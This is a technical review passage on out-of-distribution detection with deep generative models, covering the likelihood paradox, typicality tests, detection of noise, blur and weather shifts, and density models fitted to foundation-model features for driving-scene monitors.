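Samples rarely fall in the region of highest density because it has so little volume. Going from half the typical distance to the full distance lowers the density by a factor of $e^{1152}$. But the sphere at the full distance has $2^{3071}$, or about $e^{2129}$, times the surface area of the sphere at half the distance, which more than offsets the fall in density.

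*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed that something similar happens with images. The typical set of a distribution contains the points whose log-density is close to its average value, $-H$. For the Gaussian, it is a thin shell at a radius of about 55. House numbers could have a high density under a model of CIFAR-10 and still lie outside its typical set, just as the origin lies outside the shell. This would explain why the model never generates a house number. The paper also mentions that an all-black image had the highest density of any tested under a model of clothing images, although that model never generates one.

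### Is the model wrong?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject this explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They argue that sampling from the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, so the true density of house numbers is zero and a model that gives them a high density is wrong. If outliers never occur among ID images, a plain density score from a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

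Zhang and colleagues also point out awkward consequences of assuming that house numbers belong to the CIFAR-10 distribution. No detector could separate the two sets perfectly, and a wrong model could detect better than a perfect one. One such model is proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$, the ratio that an ideal supervised detector learns. They also call the choice of the typical set arbitrary. In the Gaussian example, the solid ball of radius 58 also contains over 99.9% of the probability, but unlike the typical set, it includes the origin.

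The point about perfect separation is weak on its own. A detector that measures distance from the origin of the Gaussian would almost never confuse outliers near the origin with ID data, even though the two overlap in principle. The claim about the actual photographs is more convincing, because a density model of animals and vehicles is surely wrong in some way if it rates images of house numbers as more likely than its own training images.

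In a simple case of such an error, *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) fits a single Gaussian to one-dimensional data and gets a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The fitted density is highest at 0, where the original data hardly ever fall. Data in two tight clusters around $-1$ and 1 would have this effect.

With images, an error can be much harder to notice. Suppose someone mixes the density of Glow trained on CIFAR-10, with a weight of 99%, and the density of Glow trained on house numbers, with a weight of 1%. The second model needs 2.057 bits per dimension for new house numbers. The mixture's score on CIFAR-10 images gets worse by at most $\log_2(1/0.99)/3072$, or 0.000005 bits per dimension. For house numbers, it needs at most

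$$2.057+\frac{\log_2 100}{3072}\approx 2.059$$

bits per dimension, far less than the 3.464 for CIFAR-10. Even with a weight of $2^{-4000}$, too small for a house number ever to appear among the samples, house numbers would still have the higher average density.

This removes much of the conflict between the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues are probably right that the density is wrong, and the difference between density and probability explains why the error shows up in neither the training loss nor the samples. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density there is another with the same values on every training image and arbitrarily high values on any finite list of outliers. The density a trained model assigns to outliers therefore depends on the model's design as well as on the training objective.

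Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022, and it shows how the other explanations fit in:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta]=D(q\,\|\,p_\theta)-D(p\,\|\,p_\theta)+H(q)-H(p).$$

Low variance, predictable pixels and simple images all tend to make $H(q)$ smaller than $H(p)$, which pushes the difference below zero. The term $D(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$ raises the difference. It would be infinite for a perfect model that gave outliers no probability, but for the mixture above it is at most a few nats more than for a model trained on the house numbers. Because the mixture wrongly gives outliers some probability, this term can stay small enough for their low entropy to make the difference negative.

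### Correcting the score

Several fixes keep the density model but change how the detector uses it. As Serrà and colleagues describe, Jie Ren and colleagues proposed in 2019 to compare two models. One is trained on ID images and the other on randomly altered copies of them, which keep much of the background but lose the details. Subtracting the second log-density from the first should cancel the contribution of anything both models predict easily, such as a black background. This works only if both models capture the background equally well.

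Serrà and colleagues replace the second model with a compressor. If $L(x)$ is the size of the compressed image in bits per dimension and $d$ is the number of dimensions, their score is

$$S(x)=-\frac{1}{d}\log_2 p_\theta(x)-L(x),$$

and a higher value means that the image is more likely to be an outlier. Suppose the compressor needs 4 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image and almost none for a plain gray one. With the Glow densities of Nalisnick and colleagues, $S$ is about $-0.5$ for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.6 for the gray one, so the gray image no longer passes as normal. The table gives AUROCs for two models trained on CIFAR-10.

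| Test images | Glow, density | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

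The correction fixes the worst failures but helps much less with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, whose images are about as complex as the training data. The Glow results also slightly overstate how well the method detects outliers, because Serrà and colleagues used the training images as their ID sample. The corrected Glow score gave an AUROC of 0.618 even for new CIFAR-10 images, where 0.5 would be correct, so part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may only reflect the difference between training images and new ones.

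Typicality tests reject densities that are too high as well as those that are too low. The test of Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of $M$ images and computes

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p_\theta(x_m)-\hat H\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the training set. It rejects the whole batch if $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds a threshold computed from held-out ID images. In the Gaussian example, single samples have a log-density that varies by about 39 nats around its mean, so a point at the origin, 1,536 nats away, would be rejected even in a batch of one.

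Nalisnick and colleagues report that the typicality test detected outliers in several of the difficult cases, but that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. Kirichenko and colleagues object that inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely ID or entirely OOD. A driving camera, for example, might record one frame with a pallet among hundreds without. The test also fails if the outliers have the same range of densities as the ID data. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalises the test, gets good results on the earlier benchmarks, and concludes that a failed density score is not conclusive evidence of a bad model.

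No such repair can work for all outliers. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, for any score computed from the true ID density there are outlier distributions that it can't distinguish from ID data at all. For example, moving each sample from the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian onto the first axis, at the same distance from the origin, produces outliers whose densities have exactly the same distribution as those of real samples. A density score and a typicality test would therefore both have an AUROC of 0.5, even though, if the coordinates were pixels, these outliers would be plain gray images with a single extreme pixel.

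Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that existing fixes reduce each image to one or a few numbers. They instead use a probabilistic circuit, a density model that contains densities for smaller groups of pixels as well as for the whole image. Their test compares the averages of many of these densities over a batch. This makes it less likely to miss outliers, but they acknowledge that two different distributions can still have the same averages.

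### Adding noise to suspicious images

To raise the entropy of the outliers, Kim and Yoon first added Gaussian noise to the house numbers but not to the ID images. Glow's AUROC rose from near zero to almost 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. A real detector can't use this method, because it requires knowing in advance which images are outliers.

Their method, SPEM, therefore estimates how much noise to add. It uses a separate network, pretrained on a large image set such as ImageNet, to compute features for each ID training image, and stores them. For a new image, SPEM finds the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between its features and any stored ones. It then adds noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed setting, and uses the flow's density of the noisy image as the score. Kim and Yoon report that ID images scored higher than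 outliers on ten pairs of datasets.

Kim and Yoon also tested a version in which the flow receives the noise without the image, and it did about as well. They take this as evidence that entropy determines the density and that the content of the image matters little. The result also suggests that the flow adds little to the detection. With features scaled to length 1, the squared distance to the nearest stored image is $2(1-\lambda)$, so $\lambda$ ranks images exactly as the KNN score with $k=1$ does. In the noise-only version, the flow just measures the amount of noise, which is set by the nearest-neighbour score.

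### Why tables of data rarely show the effect

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow's plain density score on 47 tabular datasets, where each example is a row of measurements. The flow had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of 14 methods, and the next best had 0.836. The reversal seen with images was rare.

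How rare reversals are depends partly on the definition. Kim and colleagues count a reversal only if most other methods beat the flow and each of those beats it by a clear margin. On the yeast dataset, the flow had an AUROC below 0.5, but this didn't count because most of the other methods were also below 0.5 and one beat the flow by only 0.0002. Kim and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, so all the methods had some help from outliers.

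There are two proposed reasons for the difference between tables and images. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the Gaussian example with 10% less variance shows how much the number of dimensions can matter. Columns in a table are also usually less correlated than neighbouring pixels, so a flow has fewer generic patterns to use.

An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues suggests that the number of dimensions isn't the main reason. They replaced the 3,072 pixel values of each image with 1,792 features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the data still had more than half as many dimensions. A flow trained on the CIFAR-10 features detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.06 on pixels.

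## Can pixel-level models detect noise, blur and changed light?

A flow fitted to pixels mostly learns to predict each pixel from its neighbours, so its density is a poor guide to whether a photograph shows a horse or a house number. But camera noise, blur and fog change how neighbouring pixels relate, so a pixel-level density might be better at detecting covariate shift than semantic shift. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues tested this in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), using several models trained only on undamaged images.

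### Fine detail given the coarse image

Viviers and colleagues define the two shifts by spatial frequency. A low-pass filter $l$, which blurs the image slightly, splits it into a coarse part and a fine part:

$$x_L=l(x),\qquad x_H=x-l(x).$$

Under covariate shift, the fine detail that goes with a given coarse image changes, while the coarse images stay about the same:

$$P'(X_H|X_L)\neq P(X_H|X_L),\qquad P'(X_L)\approx P(X_L).$$

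Semantic shift has the reverse effect, changing the coarse images while leaving each with the kind of fine detail expected from the training data.

This definition suits noise and blur. A noisy picture of a car has the usual coarse shape but too much grain, and a blurred one has too little detail. The definition suits changes of light less well. If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount $c$, then $l(x+c)=l(x)+c$ and $x_H$ stays the same. Only the coarse image changes, so a brighter street would count as a semantic shift. Fog falls in between because it lowers the contrast of distant objects in both coarse and fine detail.

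CovariateFlow, the method that Viviers and colleagues propose, is a normalizing flow for the conditional density of the fine detail:

$$\log p(x_H|x_L)=\log\mathcal{N}(z;0,I)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x_H;x_L)}{\partial x_H}\right|,\qquad z=f(x_H;x_L).$$

Each coupling layer receives the coarse image as an extra input, so the flow only has to model how sharp and grainy a given scene should be, not what scenes look like. Another layer lets the amount of grain depend on brightness, as it does in real cameras. The flow has under a million parameters, compared with 44 million for the Glow model in the same tests.

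Giving the flow the coarse image as an extra input matters more than training it on fine detail alone. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, a version trained on whole images had an average AUROC of 0.678, and one trained only on fine detail had 0.655. Adding the coarse image as an input to every coupling layer raised the average to 0.749.

### Two scores that fail in opposite directions

Viviers and colleagues compute two scores from each flow, the log-density and the length of its gradient, $\lVert\nabla_x\log p(x)\rVert$. The gradient length measures how steeply the log-density changes when the pixels change, and a large value counts as a sign of an outlier. They call the gradient score "typicality", but it differs from the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues, which compares the log-density itself with its average.

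A model of a single pixel shows why the two scores disagree. Suppose the flow predicts the pixel from its neighbours with an expected error of $\sigma$, and the actual error is $r$. The log-density is then $-\log\sigma-r^2/2\sigma^2$, leaving out a constant, and the size of its gradient is $|r|/\sigma^2$. When the error is about as large as expected, the log-density is about $-\log\sigma-\tfrac12$ and the gradient size is about $1/\sigma$.

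Blur makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so $\sigma$ falls. If $\sigma$ halves, the log-density rises by 0.69 nats per pixel and the gradient doubles. Noise that doubles $\sigma$ lowers the log-density by the same amount and halves the gradient. The density score therefore detects noisy images but makes blurred ones look more normal than the training data, and the gradient score does the opposite. Real flows are more complicated, but Glow's results on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. Its density score had an AUROC of 1.000 on Gaussian noise and 0.190 on Gaussian blur, while its gradient score had 0.002 and 0.707.

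The Normalized Score Distance (NSD) combines the two:

$$\text{NSD}(x)=\left|\frac{\log p(x)-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right|+\left|\frac{\lVert\nabla_x\log p(x)\rVert-\mu_T}{\sigma_T}\right|.$$

Here $\mu_L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-density on ID images, and $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$ are the same for the gradient's length. A high NSD marks an outlier. For example, a blurred image whose log-density is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose gradient length is 2 above average has an NSD of 3.5. A noisy image with deviations of $-3$ and $-1$ has an NSD of 4. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the average ID image has an NSD of about 1.6. Apart from the scaling, the first term is the typicality test applied to a single image.

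### Results on damaged images

The full version of CIFAR-10-C, which Viviers and colleagues used, contains copies of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of damage at five severities. ImageNet200-C has 15 kinds of damage, also at five severities, and uses larger images from 200 ImageNet classes. Researchers usually use such sets to test whether a classifier stays accurate. When the sets are used to test detection, the original test images count as ID and every damaged copy counts as OOD. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the severities.

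| Damage | Glow, density | Glow, gradient | Glow, NSD | CovariateFlow, NSD | CovariateFlow, NSD (ImageNet200-C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.755 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.190 | 0.707 | 0.627 | 0.738 | not included |
| Lower contrast | 0.172 | 0.734 | 0.673 | 0.804 | 0.914 |
| Fog | 0.305 | 0.643 | 0.522 | 0.685 | 0.849 |
| Brightness | 0.668 | 0.396 | 0.596 | 0.579 | 0.549 |
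| Snow | 0.704 | 0.413 | 0.574 | 0.577 | 0.518 |
| JPEG compression | 0.424 | 0.843 | 0.581 | 0.474 | 0.693 |
| Average, all kinds | 0.577 | 0.416 | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.723 |

(The paper's averages are slightly inconsistent. Glow's individual density results average 0.588, not 0.577.)

CovariateFlow with the NSD has the best average on both datasets, but it still misses much of the damage, with an FPR95 of 61.7% on CIFAR-10-C. The four kinds of noise raise its average considerably, because the other 15 kinds of damage have an average AUROC of only about 0.67. Its FPR95 is 80% on fog, and 93% on snow and 94% on brightness are barely better than guessing. In a driving camera, this detector would therefore be much better at detecting sensor noise than snow.

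The brightness result is what the frequency definition would predict, since uniform brightening leaves the fine detail alone. It may also reflect a limit on any detector. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, point out that when half the images are shifted, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\tfrac12\big(1-\text{TV}\big),$$

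where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. If TV is 0.2, even a perfect detector makes 40% errors. A slightly brightened photograph looks much like one taken on a sunnier day, and CIFAR-10 already contains plenty of those. CovariateFlow's average AUROC rose from 0.659 at the lowest severity to 0.817 at the highest.

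Combining the scores can also weaken detection. On images with Gaussian blur, CovariateFlow's density has an AUROC of 0.162, so reversing that score would give 0.838, well above the NSD's 0.738. Builders who knew that only blur would occur could use the reversed density, and those who expected only noise could use the density as it is. The NSD is for builders who don't know which to expect. Even so, the choice of filter may have relied partly on outliers, because Viviers and colleagues compared filter widths by their AUROC on the damaged ImageNet200 images.

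On ImageNet200-C, Glow's density had an average AUROC of only 0.362. Viviers and colleagues attribute the drop from CIFAR-10-C to fewer kinds of noise, but noise makes up nearly the same share of the kinds of damage in both sets (3 of 15 on ImageNet200-C and 4 of 19 on CIFAR-10-C). Glow's AUROC also fell on damage found in both sets, such as glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels (from 0.844 to 0.215).

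Mild noise was a problem for CovariateFlow too. At the second severity of Gaussian noise on ImageNet200-C, the NSD's AUROC was 0.422, worse than guessing, but it rose to 0.899 at the third. A little noise probably gives the smoothest images an average amount of detail, and the NSD is lowest for average images.

### Models with other strengths

VAE-FRL, a variational autoencoder designed to detect semantic shift, had an AUROC of 0.854 on images of house numbers but averaged only 0.572 on CIFAR-10-C. Its score includes Serrà and colleagues' correction for compressed size. Noisy images are hard to compress, so the correction makes them look more normal, and the AUROC on Gaussian noise was 0.109.

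CovariateFlow with the NSD had an AUROC of 0.900 on images of house numbers, although it is designed to detect covariate shift. This is weak evidence that it can detect new objects, because those images also have much less fine detail than CIFAR-10 photographs.

Another autoencoder, trained with an adversarial network that is itself trained to distinguish the autoencoder's outputs from real images, reached 0.892 on brightness, far above CovariateFlow, but only 0.328 on Gaussian blur. A diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise added to an image, averaged 0.675 with its reconstruction error as the score. Jaziri and colleagues use diffusion models to identify the kind of shift as well.

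Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, use the direction of the log-density's gradient, which the NSD ignores. They combine it with the gradient of a classifier output $f$, such as the probability of the predicted class:

$$\Delta f(x)+\nabla\log p(x)^{\top}\nabla f(x).$$

The term $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$, and under mild conditions the whole expression averages zero on ID data. If the ID data are standard normal in two dimensions and $f(x)=x_1$, the expression is $-x_1$. Moving the data two units along $x_1$ changes its average to $-2$, but moving them the same distance along $x_2$ leaves it at zero. In a similar experiment by Kozyra and Reinert, a density score barely changed with the direction of the shift, while their score followed the classifier's errors. The method can therefore miss a large change in the images if the change hardly affects the classifier's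 output.

### DisCoPatch

*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) has the highest reported results on damaged images. The method trains a variational autoencoder on patches of ImageNet-1K images, together with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real patches from the autoencoder's outputs. These outputs include reconstructions of real patches and patches generated from random codes. The autoencoder learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real, so they become more realistic and the discriminator has to learn to detect smaller differences. After training, only the discriminator is used, and its output is the score, rather than a density.

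The discriminator trains on fakes in place of damaged images. Reconstructions usually lack fine detail, so it learns from them to reject blur. According to Caetano and colleagues, the generated patches train it to detect excess fine detail, as in noisy images.

The method also relies on batch normalization, a common network layer that subtracts the mean $\mu$ of each feature and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. A trained network normally uses values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stored during training, but Caetano and colleagues compute them from the current batch. In a trial with whole images, this raised the average AUROC on new classes similar to those in ImageNet-1K from 0.384 to 0.649 for single images, 0.902 for batches of 16 and 0.993 for batches of 64.

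Each of these batches contained either only ID images or only outliers, and a camera can't sort its images that way in advance. DisCoPatch therefore cuts 64 random patches from a single image, treats them as a batch and averages their scores. The AUROC on damaged images was 0.930 with 4 patches, 0.972 with 64 and 0.974 with 512. Replacing batch normalization with a layer that normalizes each patch separately lowered the 64-patch AUROC to 0.862.

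The table compares DisCoPatch with two detectors based on large pretrained networks. RankFeat removes the strongest component from a classifier's features, and MOODv2 uses a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. SSB-hard and NINCO contain new classes similar to the known ones, while those in iNaturalist and OpenImage-O are less similar. All values are AUROCs.

| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Damaged images (ImageNet-C) |
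|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisCoPatch | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.991 | 0.944 | 0.972 |
| RankFeat | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.924 | 0.913 |
| MOODv2 | 0.850 | 0.927 | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.705 |

DisCoPatch had an FPR95 of 10.6% on damaged images and 3.4% on fog. The paper's abstract gives a lower AUROC for damaged images, 0.955. Its weakest result was on JPEG compression, where the AUROC was 0.818 and fell as the compression became stronger. DisCoPatch was less reliable on new classes than the AUROCs suggest, with an FPR95 of 39.0% on NINCO.

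These results would make DisCoPatch the best single detector for both kinds of shift, but differences in image scaling may have contributed to them. Caetano and colleagues took their ID images from a copy of ImageNet-1K already scaled to 256 by 256 pixels. The other images came from different sources, and the standard ImageNet-C files are 224 by 224 pixels. Scaling those up to 256 smooths the fine detail, whether or not the image is damaged. Viviers and colleagues warn that resizing can significantly alter an image's high-frequency statistics, which DisCoPatch's discriminator learns to examine.

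Some results would fit this explanation. DisCoPatch detected even the mildest brightening with an AUROC of 0.914, while most other detectors scored about 0.6. It also did very well on SSB-hard, whose new classes come from the larger ImageNet collection, although it was trained without class labels and examines only small patches. Caetano and colleagues report no test on clean ImageNet photographs resized in the same way as the outliers. Such a test would show how much of the performance comes from the damage and the new classes rather than from the resizing.

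### Does DisCoPatch need outliers?

Caetano and colleagues call DisCoPatch unsupervised, while Gabetni and colleagues class it as fully supervised and object that its training set must represent the specific shifts. It isn't a supervised OOD detector by the definition used here, because it needs no collected outliers and its autoencoder learns from ID images alone. But the fake images used to train its discriminator are artificial outliers, and this training teaches the discriminator to detect only the kinds of damage that resemble an autoencoder's mistakes.

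Gabetni and colleagues propose S-PUNA, which learns from clean images and an unlabelled mixture of clean and shifted ones, much as WOODS does for new objects. It compares features from a middle layer of a pretrained vision transformer, and labels the images in the mixture closest to the clean set "ID" and the most distant ones "shifted". It repeats this with the growing sets until the variety among the shifted images stops increasing, then trains a classifier on the labels. Gabetni and colleagues report that S-PUNA matches fully supervised training and also works on kinds of shift that were not in the mixture. The driving camera's builders would still need to record some changed conditions to train it.

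## Does a density fitted to foundation-model features detect both kinds of shift?

Pixel-level densities react mainly to fine detail, and a classifier's features retain mainly what separates its known classes. Keser and colleagues instead fitted densities to the features of vision foundation models, which are image encoders pretrained on very large, varied datasets and reused unchanged for other tasks. An encoder trained on hundreds of millions of web images may represent fog, and may represent a pallet differently from a patch of road, without having been trained to detect road debris.

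### From a street image to a score

To build the monitor, Keser and colleagues pass every Cityscapes training image through a frozen encoder and store the feature vectors $f_1,\dots,f_n$. They then fit a density model, or a simpler substitute, to these vectors. The same encoder turns each new image into a vector $f$, and the fitted model gives that vector a score $c(f)$. Only the density model learns from Cityscapes. The monitor doesn't need access to the network that labels the road, so it can be used even when a supplier keeps that network secret.

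They tested 19 encoders from four families:

- **CLIP** learned to match 400 million web images with their captions.
- **DINO** learned from ImageNet without labels, by giving similar outputs to different crops of the same picture.
- **DINOv2** is a successor trained on 142 million images.
- **Grounding DINO** detects objects that match a text description. The monitor uses only its image encoder, a Swin transformer, which processes an image at several scales. The larger version is called Swin-B and the smaller one Swin-T.

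The monitor gives one score for the whole image, so it can't show where the pallet is. Keser and colleagues chose a single score because detectors that score each pixel raise many false alarms. A full-size Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so even an error rate of one in a million would produce about two wrong pixels per image.

### Five ways to score the features

The simplest score is the average cosine similarity between the new image and all the training images,

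$$c_{\text{APS}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{f\cdot f_i}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert f_i\rVert}.$$

A cheaper version compares the new image with the average training vector $\bar f=\frac1n\sum_i f_i$:

$$c_{\text{MFS}}(f)=\frac{f\cdot\bar f}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert\bar f\rVert}.$$

If all training vectors have length 1, then $c_{\text{APS}}(f)=\lVert\bar f\rVert\,c_{\text{MFS}}(f)$. Since $\lVert\bar f\rVert$ is the same for every new image, the two scores rank images identically. Keser and colleagues call the average similarity too slow for real-time use because it compares the new image with every training image, but when the vectors are normalised, one comparison with the mean training vector is enough.

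The one-class support vector machine (SVM) looks for a boundary that has most of the training images on one side and the origin on the other. It first maps the features into a higher-dimensional space with a function $\phi$, then solves

$$\min_{w,\xi,\rho}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i-\rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\phi(f_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge0.$$

The variable $\xi_i$ measures how far training image $i$ falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and $\nu$ limits the fraction of training images that may do so. The score, $w\cdot\phi(f)-\rho$, gives the new image's position relative to the boundary. With one common choice of $\phi$, the score amounts to a weighted count of nearby training images.

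The Gaussian mixture adds up $K$ bell-shaped clusters with weights $\pi_k$, means $\mu_k$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_k$:

$$c_{\text{GMM}}(f)=\log\sum_{k=1}^K\pi_k\,\mathcal N(f;\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

The fifth score is the log-density from a Real-NVP flow. The flow uses coupling layers like those used on pixels, but its input is a feature vector, such as the 1,024 features from CLIP's largest ResNet. Keser and colleagues tried flows with two, four or six steps and chose between them using held-out Cityscapes training images.

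### A Gaussian-mixture score by hand

Suppose that the encoder produces only two features and that the training images form two equally common clusters, wide avenues around $\mu_1=(6,0)$ and narrow lanes around $\mu_2=(0,6)$. Both clusters have the identity matrix as their covariance, so the density of one cluster is

$$\mathcal N(f;\mu_k,I)=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-\lVert f-\mu_k\rVert^2/2}.$$

A new avenue has the features $(6,1)$. Its squared distance is 1 from the avenues and $36+25=61$ from the lanes, so its score is

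$$\log\Big[\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{2\pi}\big(e^{-0.5}+e^{-30.5}\big)\Big]=\log 0.0483=-3.03.$$

An unfamiliar scene has the features $(3,3)$, with a squared distance of 18 from both clusters. Its score is

$$\log\Big[\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{2\pi}\big(e^{-9}+e^{-9}\big)\Big]=\log 0.0000196=-10.84.$$

With a threshold of $-5.53$, the detector accepts 95% of images drawn from this mixture. It therefore accepts the avenue and rejects the unfamiliar scene, whose density is about 2,500 times lower.

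Similarity to the mean gives the opposite ranking. The average training vector is $(3,3)$, so the unfamiliar scene has a similarity of 1, the highest possible, while the avenue has 0.81. The main reason to fit a density is that one average can't represent two separate clusters.

With real features, the number of clusters is harder to choose. For 1,024 features, each cluster has 525,824 parameters in its mean and covariance, while Cityscapes has 2,975 training images. Keser and colleagues choose $K$ by the Akaike information criterion,

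$$\text{AIC}=2\,(\text{number of parameters})-2\log L,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture, and keep the $K$ with the lowest value. An extra cluster lowers this criterion only if it raises the log-density by about 177 nats per image. However, the criterion is derived for samples much larger than the number of parameters, so it offers little assurance here that the chosen mixture describes street scenes well.

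### Results by kind of shift

In most tests, the density models were fitted to the Cityscapes training set, and the Cityscapes validation set served as the ID test data. Three sets of altered Cityscapes images came from Bravo, which adds lens flare, raindrops on the lens or unfamiliar objects. The objects are added by inpainting, where a generative model redraws part of the picture.

The images of real bad weather came from ACDC, a collection of 4,006 driving images taken in fog, rain, snow or at night, each paired with a clear-weather image of the same place. For these tests, Keser and colleagues fitted the density to ACDC's own clear-weather images. This is a good control, because a detector fitted to Cityscapes could have reacted to the change of camera or city instead of the weather.

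The table gives the FPR95 of the flow for one encoder from each family.

| Test images | Grounding DINO Swin-B | CLIP RN50x64 | DINO ViT-B/8 | DINOv2 ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Inserted objects | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Light artificial fog | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Dense artificial fog | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Artificial lens flare | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
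| Artificial raindrops on lens | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Real fog | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Night | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Real rain | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Snow | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Swin-B with a flow detects both kinds of shift. It misses about one in six Lost and Found frames and almost none of the frames with dense fog, night or snow. In the experiments described so far, no detector trained on pixels or on a classifier's outputs came close to detecting both kinds this well, although most of those experiments used other datasets.

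The monitor is weaker on mild changes. Keser and colleagues label the two fog levels 0.05 and 0.2, which probably stand for a fog thickness $\beta$ of 0.005 and 0.02 per metre, the values used in the public version of Foggy Cityscapes. If so, 61% of the light heading to the camera from a car 100 metres away would reach it in the thinner fog, and 14% in the denser fog. With Swin-B, the monitor misses more than a third of the images with thinner fog. Whether that matters depends on how well the car's other software works in such fog.

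The two rain results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the artificial rain puts visible drops on the lens, while the ACDC rain images mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped. Puddles and reflections change the picture much less than drops all over it do.

Keser and colleagues also tested both shifts together, using the obstacle images from SegmentMeIfYouCan and the Indian Driving Dataset. Swin-B with a flow had an FPR95 of 0.00 on both, as did several other encoders. They consider this expected because the images deviate more from the training data. But the images also come from other cameras and other places, and either difference could be enough for a detector to reject them. CLIP RN50x64 also had an FPR95 of 0.00 on the SegmentMeIfYouCan images, but this is poor evidence that it detected the obstacles, because it accepted 43% of the images with inserted objects.

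### What gives the inserted objects away?

The inserted objects avoid the problem of different cameras and places, since the rest of each picture comes from Cityscapes. But inpainting can leave traces, such as unnaturally smooth texture or a faint seam, and a density model could react to these rather than to the object itself. Keser and colleagues do not suggest this, but the results give some reason to suspect it.

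One reason is that Swin-B with a flow finds inserted objects much more easily than real lost cargo, with an FPR95 of 0.02 against 0.16. The same encoder with average similarity has an AUROC of only 0.60 on the inserted objects, compared with 0.88 on Lost and Found. This suggests that the flow isn't detecting a large overall change in the features, which is consistent with a subtle trace but also with a small object, so this evidence is weak on its own.

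Another reason is that Swin-B does almost perfectly on all three Bravo sets, including lens flare. If the Bravo images were resized or compressed differently from the original Cityscapes files, a detector could recognise the processing. One control would be to pass unaltered Cityscapes images through the same processing, and another would be to inpaint familiar objects such as cars. If the monitor rejected those images too, most of the 0.02 would have little to do with new objects.

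Lost and Found has no such traces because people physically placed the objects on the road. Its different lighting may still help the monitor, but 0.16 better indicates how the monitor would perform on a real pallet.

### The encoder matters more than its size

The choice of encoder can determine whether the monitor works. With a flow, the FPR95 on Lost and Found ranges from 0.16 for the two Grounding DINO encoders to 0.88 for DINO's ResNet-50. The same ResNet-50 has an AUROC of only 0.58 on inserted objects.

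Larger encoders aren't reliably better. On real fog, the smallest DINOv2 encoder has an FPR95 of 0.24 with a flow, while the two largest have 0.59 and 0.46. The best encoder is also the slowest, processing about 16 full-size images per second on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 64 for CLIP's ResNet-50. Keser and colleagues suggest saving time by checking only every few frames or shrinking the images, but shrinking them could remove distant objects.

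Each encoder also works best with a different score. The table shows FPR95 on Lost and Found.

| Encoder | Average similarity | Similarity to mean | One-class SVM | Gaussian mixture | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO Swin-B | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
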